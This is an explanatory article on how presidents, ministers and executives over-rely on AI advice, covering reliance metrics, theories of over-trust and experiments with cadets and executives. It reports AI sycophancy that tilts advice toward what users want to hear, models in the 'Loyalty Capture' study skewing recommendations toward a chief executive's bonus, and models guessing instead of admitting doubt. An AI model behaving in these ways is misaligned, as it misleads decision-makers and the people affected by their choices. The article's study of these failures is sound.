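# Over-reliance on AI advice in high-stakes government and leadership decisions

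## What counts as over-reliance on AI advice

Over-reliance on AI advice means following an AI system's advice when that advice is wrong. Psychologists and engineers studied the same failure in older kinds of automation well before chatbots existed. It now matters to governments and large organisations because presidents, ministers, military commanders and senior executives consult AI systems or act on papers that their staff wrote with AI help. A leader can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice because a machine produced it. A leader who follows an AI system nearly all the time may be making a serious mistake or a sensible choice, depending on how often the system is right and how good the leader's own judgement is.

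### Why a fluent answer can be false

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer in ordinary language. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, so that it learns which words tend to follow which, and then train it further to give useful answers. The model builds a reply one piece at a time, and each piece is a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure does not guarantee a true reply, because a sentence with the wrong date can be just as natural in English as the same sentence with the right one.

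In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why the first stage of training makes some errors almost unavoidable. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they predict that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the text is true. Later training reduces such errors. But most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher than admitting doubt. In May 2025 the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

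Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this as a further source of falsehoods. Models have improved, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists fabricated information and misleading advice among current systems' failures. The wording of an answer gives the reader little warning of these failures. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

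### Three routes to the leader's desk

A leader who types a question into a chatbot knows where the answer came from and can ask a follow-up. But the follow-up answer comes from the same model, so it is not an independent check on the first.

Staff may also use a chatbot to write a briefing, and a leader who sees a colleague's name on it may not know that a chatbot was involved. If the briefing contains a false claim, the staff member over-relied on the AI, and the leader's mistake, if any, was trusting the staff member to have checked it. Briefings rarely give a yes-or-no answer, so researchers need a different way to measure over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers and measured how much they influenced the texts participants submitted.

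On the remaining route, the organisation runs a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, summarises or recommends options for a person to decide on. The leader may see only a score or a ranked list. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 people who work in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector, or who study people in those fields. One interviewee from law pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but can do very little to challenge a number from a risk-scoring system. Some interviewees were more positive about chatbots, because a chatbot at least allows a conversation.

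### Reliance, trust and the two kinds of mistake

Reliance is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A survey of ministers' trust in AI therefore does not measure how far they rely on it.

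Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong, then following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. A person who accepts all AI advice is therefore not relying on it appropriately, no matter how good the AI is.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that can lead to these mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking once the machine has answered. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this aversion can lead people to ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. A tendency does not always produce a mistake. For example, an official with a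 strong automation bias does not over-rely on AI advice when all of it happens to be right.

Some researchers object that the usual definition makes over-reliance depend partly on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and has an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person should clearly follow the adviser, yet the usual definition marks that choice as inappropriate on the rare occasion when the adviser is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right.

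This seems right as a standard for blame. If a minister follows a forecasting system with an excellent record on the one day it fails, the minister has over-relied by the usual definition but has done nothing foolish. The usual definition is still useful because it makes cases easier to count. An investigator who knows the right answers can apply it without estimating how well the minister would have done alone.

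### Measuring influence: the weight of advice

When the advice is a number, researchers often ask a person for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. The weight of advice is how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a minister first puts the cost of a project at 100 million, the AI's estimate is 200 million, and the minister settles on 180 million. The weight is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.8. A weight of 0 would mean that the minister ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that the minister adopted it outright. (The figure can fall outside that range if someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it, and it has no value when the advice matches the first estimate.)

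This weight measures only how much the advice influenced the minister. The minister was right to move if the project ends up costing 190 million, but gave up a nearly correct figure if it costs 110 million. The weight is 0.8 in both cases, so a researcher looking for over-reliance has to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

### Measuring mistakes: a hundred recommendations

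Yes-or-no advice allows a more direct count. Suppose a leader receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and responds as follows.

| | Leader accepts | Leader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| AI is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the leader accepts, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct recommendations that the leader rejects, which is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. The leader ends up right 90 times, 88 times by accepting good advice and twice by rejecting bad advice. The AI alone would also have been right 90 times, because the leader overruled it correctly twice and wrongly twice.

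With yes-or-no decisions, overruling the AI helps only if the leader is right more than half the time when doing so, so general suspicion is not enough. A warier leader who rejected five of the wrong recommendations and five of the right ones would have an over-reliance rate of 50% rather than 80%, but would still be right exactly 90 times.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two sources of loss that a single rate combines. One is following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other is following or overruling it on the wrong occasions. In a simplified version of their calculation, if the leader had the information needed to spot every error, overruling four wrong recommendations would have produced 94 right decisions. The leader therefore lost four decisions by overruling the AI on the wrong occasions and another six by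 overruling it too rarely.

A change that makes people follow AI advice more may not help them judge whether the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the written specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the system more, although the experimenters had arranged the cases so that the system was no more likely to be right when they agreed. When the two conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions. The paper also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

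Published rates are hard to compare because studies use different denominators. The leader's eight wrong acceptances are 80% of the wrong recommendations but 8% of all decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions in teams with AI help, reports an over-reliance rate of 1.7% of the cases in which the human team was right at first. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

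### What the leader thought beforehand

The table also leaves out what the leader would have decided without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues argue that researchers must record a person's initial decision before showing the advice, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the AI misled that person or the person was already wrong.

Suppose the leader started with the right answer on six of the 10 wrong recommendations and abandoned it in four. In another four cases, the leader started with the wrong answer and the AI confirmed it. All eight count towards the 80%, but the AI changed the leader's mind in only four. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten counted confirmed errors as over-reliance and ten used the narrower measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, which exclude them.

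Those narrower measures are how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues tried them on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations of the advice, participants switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and kept their own answer despite incorrect advice about 72% of the time. Under-reliance was the bigger problem in that experiment, so taking advice from a machine does not always lead to over-reliance.

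For a leader, though, errors that the AI confirmed also matter. An aide might have objected and stopped them, but a leader finds it easier not to ask an aide when an AI system already agrees.

### Frequent use is a different thing

None of these measures depends on how often a leader consults an AI system. Yu and colleagues define reliance as the rate at which people replace their own first decisions with the tool's output, and they distinguish it from an organisation's choice to buy the tool and a decision-maker's choice to consult it regularly. A minister who uses a chatbot twenty times a day to find documents, and then reads them, may never over-rely on it, whereas one who uses it once a year may over-rely on it by copying a false claim into a speech.

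Records of use and a high rate of agreement therefore cannot establish over-reliance. The leader in the example accepted 96 of 100 recommendations. If all 100 had been right, the leader would have under-relied on the AI four times and never over-relied on it.

Heavy use may still do harm gradually. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from dependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, but a leader who has lost the habit of working through problems is presumably less able to notice a bad answer.

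### Why it is hard to detect at the top

Calculating any of the rates above requires knowing which advice was wrong. Experimenters know this in a laboratory, but in a cabinet room often nobody does, and there may be too few decisions of any one kind to calculate a useful rate. If a leader makes ten comparable decisions a year with an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, there is about a 35% chance that none of the year's advice is wrong. With an adviser that is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. In a year without errors, the leader could accept all the advice without thinking and still have a perfect record, so the habit would show only when the adviser made an error.

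Feedback, when it comes, is slow and hard to interpret. A sanctions policy may take years to succeed or fail, and the reasons may have little to do with the advice behind it. If the AI system recommends against an operation and the leader calls it off, nobody finds out how the operation would have gone. Ibrahim and colleagues make the related point that over-reliance is harder to detect, and may matter more, in ethical judgements and other questions with no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

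High stakes may make people more careful. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely when the benefit of a correct answer is large. However, 20 of the 22 studies in their review used lay people or crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks), so it is unclear whether heads of government behave the same way. Simple counts are also misleading when stakes are high. In the example, the over-reliance rate would be 80% even if seven of the eight wrong acceptances were trivial and the eighth started a war. Researchers also cannot rerun a real crisis without the AI to see what difference it made.

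The best chance to catch an error in AI advice is often before the decision, but some kinds of claims are easier to check than others. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. An aide can check a quoted budget figure against the published accounts in a few minutes. If the AI predicts that a rival government will back down within a month, the aide can examine the reasoning but cannot look up the answer.

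## Theories of why leaders and their offices over-trust AI advice

An aide who checks a briefing can stop an error only if someone wants the check and the aide is willing to report an unwelcome result. Theories of over-trust try to explain why one of these conditions fails. Some focus on the leader's psychology and others on how the office works. Most come from research on pilots, plant operators, programmers and ordinary chatbot users, so they are still conjectures when applied to presidents and ministers, and each needs an observation that could prove it wrong.

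### Overload and time pressure

Leaders face more decisions than they have time to study. An AI system gives them a short answer immediately, but checking it takes time they don't have. They skip the check on a small matter, nothing goes wrong, and they start skipping it on larger ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar loss of attention among people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little direction. The agents ask for approval so often that users stop looking closely at what they approve. The paper links this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do alone, the less skill and awareness its operator has left when it fails.

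If this theory is right, people in a crisis should question an AI system less. Crisis exercises suggest otherwise. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gave a group of experts a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and to weigh its proposals against the views of the people in the room. Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU). Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when an AI system had authority to decide. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

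These results count against the idea that people defer to AI immediately, but the participants were new to the tool, and the theory is about tools that have become routine. A better test would follow one office for a year or two. If its staff kept checking the same share of AI answers as they used AI more, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

### Fluency taken for competence

A leader often can't judge an answer about an unfamiliar country or technology by its content, and so judges it by its style. This works fairly well with human experts, who usually need knowledge to give a quick, clear and detailed answer, but badly with chatbots, whose false answers can be as fluent as their true ones.

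Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent wording, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. But a chatbot may name a source without having drawn its answer from it, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out in the interview *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026). Readers can check whether the source agrees with the answer, but this takes time.

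People can be impressed by an adviser without following its advice, though. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. Perhaps people already know how they feel about giving to charity, whereas a minister asking about a foreign banking system may have no existing view. The evidence against the theory would be clearer if leaders followed the same wrong advice equally often whether it was written in polished or clumsy prose.

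### The wish for confirmation

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist and dean of Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, argued in Time (2026) that leaders who consult AI can get their own assumptions back, presented as objective analysis. This could happen if a president asks how sanctions will force a rival to negotiate, which assumes that they will. A model prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy, would build its answer on that assumption. Because the answer is in neutral language and doesn't show where the assumption came from, the president would count it as a second opinion and become more confident without any new evidence.

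Leaders were selective about evidence long before chatbots existed. Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder* used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how Britain judged those of Nazi Germany. It found that intelligence organisations prioritised measures of military strength, while political leaders relied more on their own theories and on vivid information, such as impressions from meeting a foreign leader. On this account, a leader who already distrusts an adversary may dismiss its concession as a trick, even if making it required a real sacrifice.

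That history suggests that the same leader would over-rely on AI advice that agrees with them and under-rely on advice that doesn't. AI may make this choice harder to notice, because a leader who ignores an intelligence report has to overrule someone who has written down a different view, while a chatbot that agrees presents no opposing view.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, present a formal model of an AI system that has more information than its user. The system's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its messages towards what the user would like to believe. A user who underestimates the tilt mistakes it for information. A sophisticated user can correct for the predictable part of the tilt but still learns less, because the messages vary less with the facts.

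In their model, the tilt matters more the further a person's beliefs are from their wishes. A president who wants a short war but suspects it will be long therefore has more to lose from a flattering adviser than one who wants a short war and already expects it, because flattery could remove the first president's sound doubt.

Leaders may over-trust AI advice because they want confirmation, but flattering advice does not necessarily change decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants said which way they were leaning before they got a model's advice. The model framed its advice in favour of their first inclination, but the paper concludes that flattery in conversation and distorted decisions need not occur together. If leaders dropped a favourite plan when an AI system objected as readily as they adopted one when it agreed, the wish for confirmation would not explain much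 of their over-trust.

### An adviser that cannot plot or resign

Competent advisers can be dangerous to the leaders they advise. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin model a ruler choosing a close aide. A more competent aide can better tell which plotters are serious, and so is riskier to keep if the aide could gain from treason. Weak rulers therefore settle for mediocre but loyal aides. An elected leader has less to fear, but a talented minister may still want the top job, and an unhappy one may leak or resign.

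An AI system seems to offer the competence without the danger. The leader confides in it more, sees no need to discount its advice for self-interest, and gradually consults the ambitious humans less. The mistake is to assume that an adviser with no ambitions of its own must be impartial. (The leader may also be wrong about leaks, since the company that runs a chatbot may keep the conversations.)

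So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, tested whether a model's place in an organisation affects its advice. They asked eight models whether a fictional company should fund or cut various projects, and told them to be objective. Each model also saw that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if profits reached a target. When profits were about to fall just short, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts to research and marketing by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for models that reported to an outside auditor.

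The 3.8-point gap might be due to chance, and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus. A follow-up found a clearer difference, with a shift of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive. The risk seems real for some models but far from universal.

Leaders also lose a source of warning when they replace advisers who can resign with AI. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. A defence secretary's threat to quit is one such constraint, and the president also learns from it how bad a plan looks to someone who knows the subject.

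This theory predicts that leaders will confide in AI more than in an equally good human adviser with nothing to gain, such as a retired official. If they confided in both equally, AI's appeal would come from its impartiality and have little to do with its being a machine.

### How an office stops checking

Staff cuts could unintentionally weaken the checking of AI advice. If an AI system takes over drafting, a ministry might leave posts empty. The remaining officials would know less about each subject and get less practice, so they would catch fewer errors. With fewer errors caught, the system would appear to work well, and the ministry could use this to justify further cuts.

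For now this is mostly a forecast. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) expects AI to remain a tool for diplomats in the short term, and warns that foreign services slow to adopt it will lose influence. But fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* quotes a Belfer Center report as saying that AI could reduce foreign ministries to a bare minimum of staff within 15 to 20 years. If a ministry moved its drafters into checking and still caught as many planted errors as before, the theory would be wrong about that ministry.

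Caveats can disappear even in a well-staffed office. An AI system might answer that a government will probably fall if bread prices double. An analyst then leaves the condition about bread prices out of a memo, and whoever writes the minister's one-page summary leaves out "probably", so the minister reads that the government will fall. Busy readers ask for edits like these. Similar edits can remove any mention that the claim came from an AI system.

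In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found something like the first stage of this. Fifty specialists in causal inference (working out what causes what from data) analysed a dataset with an AI agent and wrote a policy recommendation. At several points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

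Both options were defensible, so this was not over-reliance as usually defined, but someone reading the justifications would rarely have learned that an AI system had shaped them. The study did not follow the recommendations up a hierarchy, so it can't show whether more caveats would have been dropped along the way. Comparing successive drafts of real briefings could show this. If briefings written with AI lost no more caveats than those written without it, the cause would be summarising in general.

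Some subordinates see an error in the AI's advice but keep quiet. They know the leader likes the tool, so contradicting it feels like contradicting the leader. Each then takes the others' silence for agreement.

The psychologist Irving Janis described much the same process among humans in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy failures that included the Bay of Pigs invasion. He argued that members of a close-knit group come to value unanimity so much that they stop assessing alternatives realistically. AI could add a seemingly authoritative voice to such a group. Chivvis and Kavanagh suggest that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge a system with a reputation for knowing everything, and one of their experts compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

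AI could also break up groupthink by criticising the preferred plan or adding options that nobody had raised. Janis recommended that leaders assign someone to criticise the group's plans, and an AI could fill that role without the career risk a human critic may face. The effect probably depends on whether the leader asks for criticism before or after showing a preference.

Instead of staying silent, subordinates may skew their advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models human advisers who expect their client to consult an AI system as well. They shift their recommendations to offset the AI system's influence, and shift them further the more likely the consultation is. A general who expects the AI system to recommend caution might therefore argue for a bolder attack than they really favour. The theory that subordinates stay silent would lose support if officials objected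 to AI-written papers as often and as openly as to papers by colleagues.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility for checking AI advice can also be divided among so many people that nobody does it. The supplier assumes that the ministry will test the system, the ministry assumes that analysts will read the output critically, and the leader assumes that both checks have been done. If the advice proves wrong, it is hard to say who was at fault, a difficulty that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discusses as the problem of many hands.

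Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for a failure often falls on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a key tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. Headlines blamed human error. Another case is the 2009 Air France crash, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying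 hours monitoring automated aircraft. News coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already recognised the problem and begun replacing the sensors.

In a government office, the nearest human is probably the aide who put the AI system's answer into a briefing. Elish's argument is about blame after a failure, but it can be extended to explain over-trust. If leaders and suppliers expect the aide to take the blame, they have less reason to make sure the system works. But the aide has more reason to check the answer, so over-trust results only if the aide lacks the time, information or authority to do so. This problem is close to Ben Green's objection to rules that rely on human oversight, a person's power to understand, question and overrule a system.

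Elish also describes a case in which no moral crumple zone formed. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Blame went to the manufacturer. This suggests that an aide in government is most exposed to blame when a scandal breaks suddenly. If inquiries into bad AI advice regularly held suppliers and senior officials responsible, the idea of a moral crumple zone would not fit government well.

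### The case for more AI advice

Almost every chain above can also occur without AI. Courtiers flattered kings fluently for centuries, and human staff drop caveats too. *The Role of Advisors* (2025), by the political scientist Tyler Jost, describes how advisers influence crises by filtering information, framing options, controlling agendas and applying political pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that officials could already choose impartial experts, but select advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. AI should therefore be compared with the advisers leaders actually have.

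AI has some clear advantages in that comparison. A leader's office can ask it the same question from opposite sides in a few minutes and test it on hundreds of past cases before relying on it, whereas few ministers would agree to such a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI systems could outperform the best human forecasters, that good AI advice could greatly improve on unaided judgement, and that developers can choose whether to build AI that flatters its users or AI that challenges them. They expect competition to favour honest models because users will prefer them, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted the more sycophantic models.

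*Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for yes-or-no decisions. AI advice helps when the errors it corrects outnumber the errors it introduces:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the AI is right × how often the person then switches) − (share where only the person is right × how often the person then switches)

Suppose a leader would be right in 70 of 100 decisions and an AI system in 80, with independent errors. Only the AI would be right in 24 decisions and only the leader in 14, so a leader who always followed the AI would make 10 more correct decisions than one who decided alone. If the AI were right in 60 decisions instead, only the AI would be right in 18 and only the leader in 28, so always following it would lead to 10 fewer correct decisions.

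Even a fairly sycophantic adviser can be better than none. Suppose the 80% system agreed with the leader in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It would then correct 12 errors and introduce seven, so the leader would be right 75 times, compared with 70 without the system and 80 without the flattery. But if the leader's human advisers would have raised the score to 78, replacing them with this system would result in three fewer good decisions.

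Keeping people involved can improve decisions even when the AI is more accurate than any of them. If a second person, as accurate and independent as the leader, settled every disagreement between the leader and the AI that is right 80% of the time and doesn't flatter, the leader would end up right about 83 times in 100.

For the optimists to be right, AI systems must give better advice than a leader's existing advisers on the questions leaders really ask, and must still disagree when the leader is wrong. The leader must also be willing to hear that disagreement. The critics' case requires that AI advice favour what the leader wants on the questions that matter most, that the leader fail to notice, and that the advice displace people who would have objected. Bryson thinks that the more powerful people are, the more they need a network around them that holds them to account. A leader could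 keep that network while also using AI.

Both sides could be right about different questions. A leader may have no preferred estimate for the cost of a bridge, but often strongly wants a particular answer about whether a rival is bluffing, and that answer is also harder to check.

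## Experiments on who follows wrong AI advice

Experiments can test part of this disagreement, because researchers can choose which advice will be wrong and count who follows it. Heads of government rarely take part in such studies, so the evidence comes from people who resemble them in some respect, such as army cadets, police officers, managers, and students who feel powerful.

### Cadets and the general public

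In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many of the US Army's future leaders, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they used only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They could judge by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also told participants either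 that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still undergoing both.

The researchers counted errors in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When these rounds included AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of it 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge and opinions of AI. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, although the cadets made only 20 such errors.

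The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft. The public identified only 52%, about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time chatbots were in common use.

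Participants' scores for knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI made no significant difference to how many errors they made once the analysis accounted for which group they belonged to. This suggests that learning about AI was not what protected the cadets. Something else in their training may have helped, such as practice at making decisions under pressure, or West Point may select people who are harder to sway.

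The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so a 45% rejection rate would mean that participants rejected its correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the figure includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, which is not aversion.

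Rejecting correct advice can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

The public sample came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it better. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

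The results followed roughly that curve. Participants with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. It also differed by skill, at more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong and 18% for people who got every round right.

These figures count every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they measure the AI's influence rather than over-reliance. The high end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 background scale.

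A smaller analysis in the same study separates good changes from bad ones, which makes it more useful. Among participants who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about half of the changes that affected accuracy for those with little AI background, and nearly 70% for those with a lot. AI background was therefore associated with better judgement about when to follow the advice, at least among people who were weak at the task. This is hard to reconcile with the West Point result. A minister who takes a short course on AI may become better at spotting bad advice, or may only become more willing to use AI advice.

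Job experience does not reliably protect people from over-relying on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow an AI system's reading of a mammogram. But it also cites a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones, meaning they more often failed to act because the automation gave no warning.

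The aircraft experiments could not detect errors in which people miss something because the AI did not mention it, since participants could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation. Such errors may matter a great deal for a leader. If an AI-written briefing on a region leaves out a troop movement, the leader has no wrong statement to accept or reject.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

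Horowitz and Kahn also draw on work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who ran experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, which suggests that people do not defer to machines in particular.

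A second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, an office recently embarrassed by bad AI advice may be much more careful than one that hasn't been, and that extra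 care may fade.

The experiments that found no automation bias compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert. They show only that people did not give the algorithm's advice more weight than the expert's, and people can still follow wrong advice from both.

### Power and confidence

Unlike most of these participants, a head of government has power, and power seems to make people less willing to take advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies that tested this, all using advice from people rather than AI.

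In the first study, 208 people who were about to begin a graduate business degree rated their own confidence and their power at work, including their say over pay, hiring and firing. Most still had full-time jobs, and on average they were 28 and had seven people reporting to them. Their co-workers rated how much they considered other people's opinions. Those with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. But the effect was small. On six-point scales for power and taking advice, someone with the highest power score would score only about a quarter of a point lower for taking advice than someone with the lowest. Co-workers also tended to rate people who took more advice as better leaders.

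In the second study, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees at seven American universities. They could then revise their estimates after seeing figures that supposedly came from another student but were correct to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, participants gave this advice a weight of 0.45, meaning they moved a little less than halfway towards the right answer. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how powerful participants felt was associated with a weight about 0.06 lower.

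People who feel powerful might also differ in other ways, so the last two studies experimentally varied participants' power. Those with more power again took less advice, which makes it more likely that power itself was responsible. In the fourth study, their final answers were also less accurate.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026) asked participants to make a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI system whose advice was always sound. Participants who thought they knew a lot about finance accepted less of the advice as the series went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld its advice.

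In earlier research, professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than lay people did, and became less accurate as a result. On this evidence, one would expect a confident prime minister to rely too little on AI advice.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

One experiment suggests the opposite. *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), describes how about 300 managers and executives looked at the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted the price a month later. Half then discussed the question with peers, while the other half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone then made a new forecast.

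The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were worse than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The researchers partly blame the authoritative tone and detail of ChatGPT's answers.

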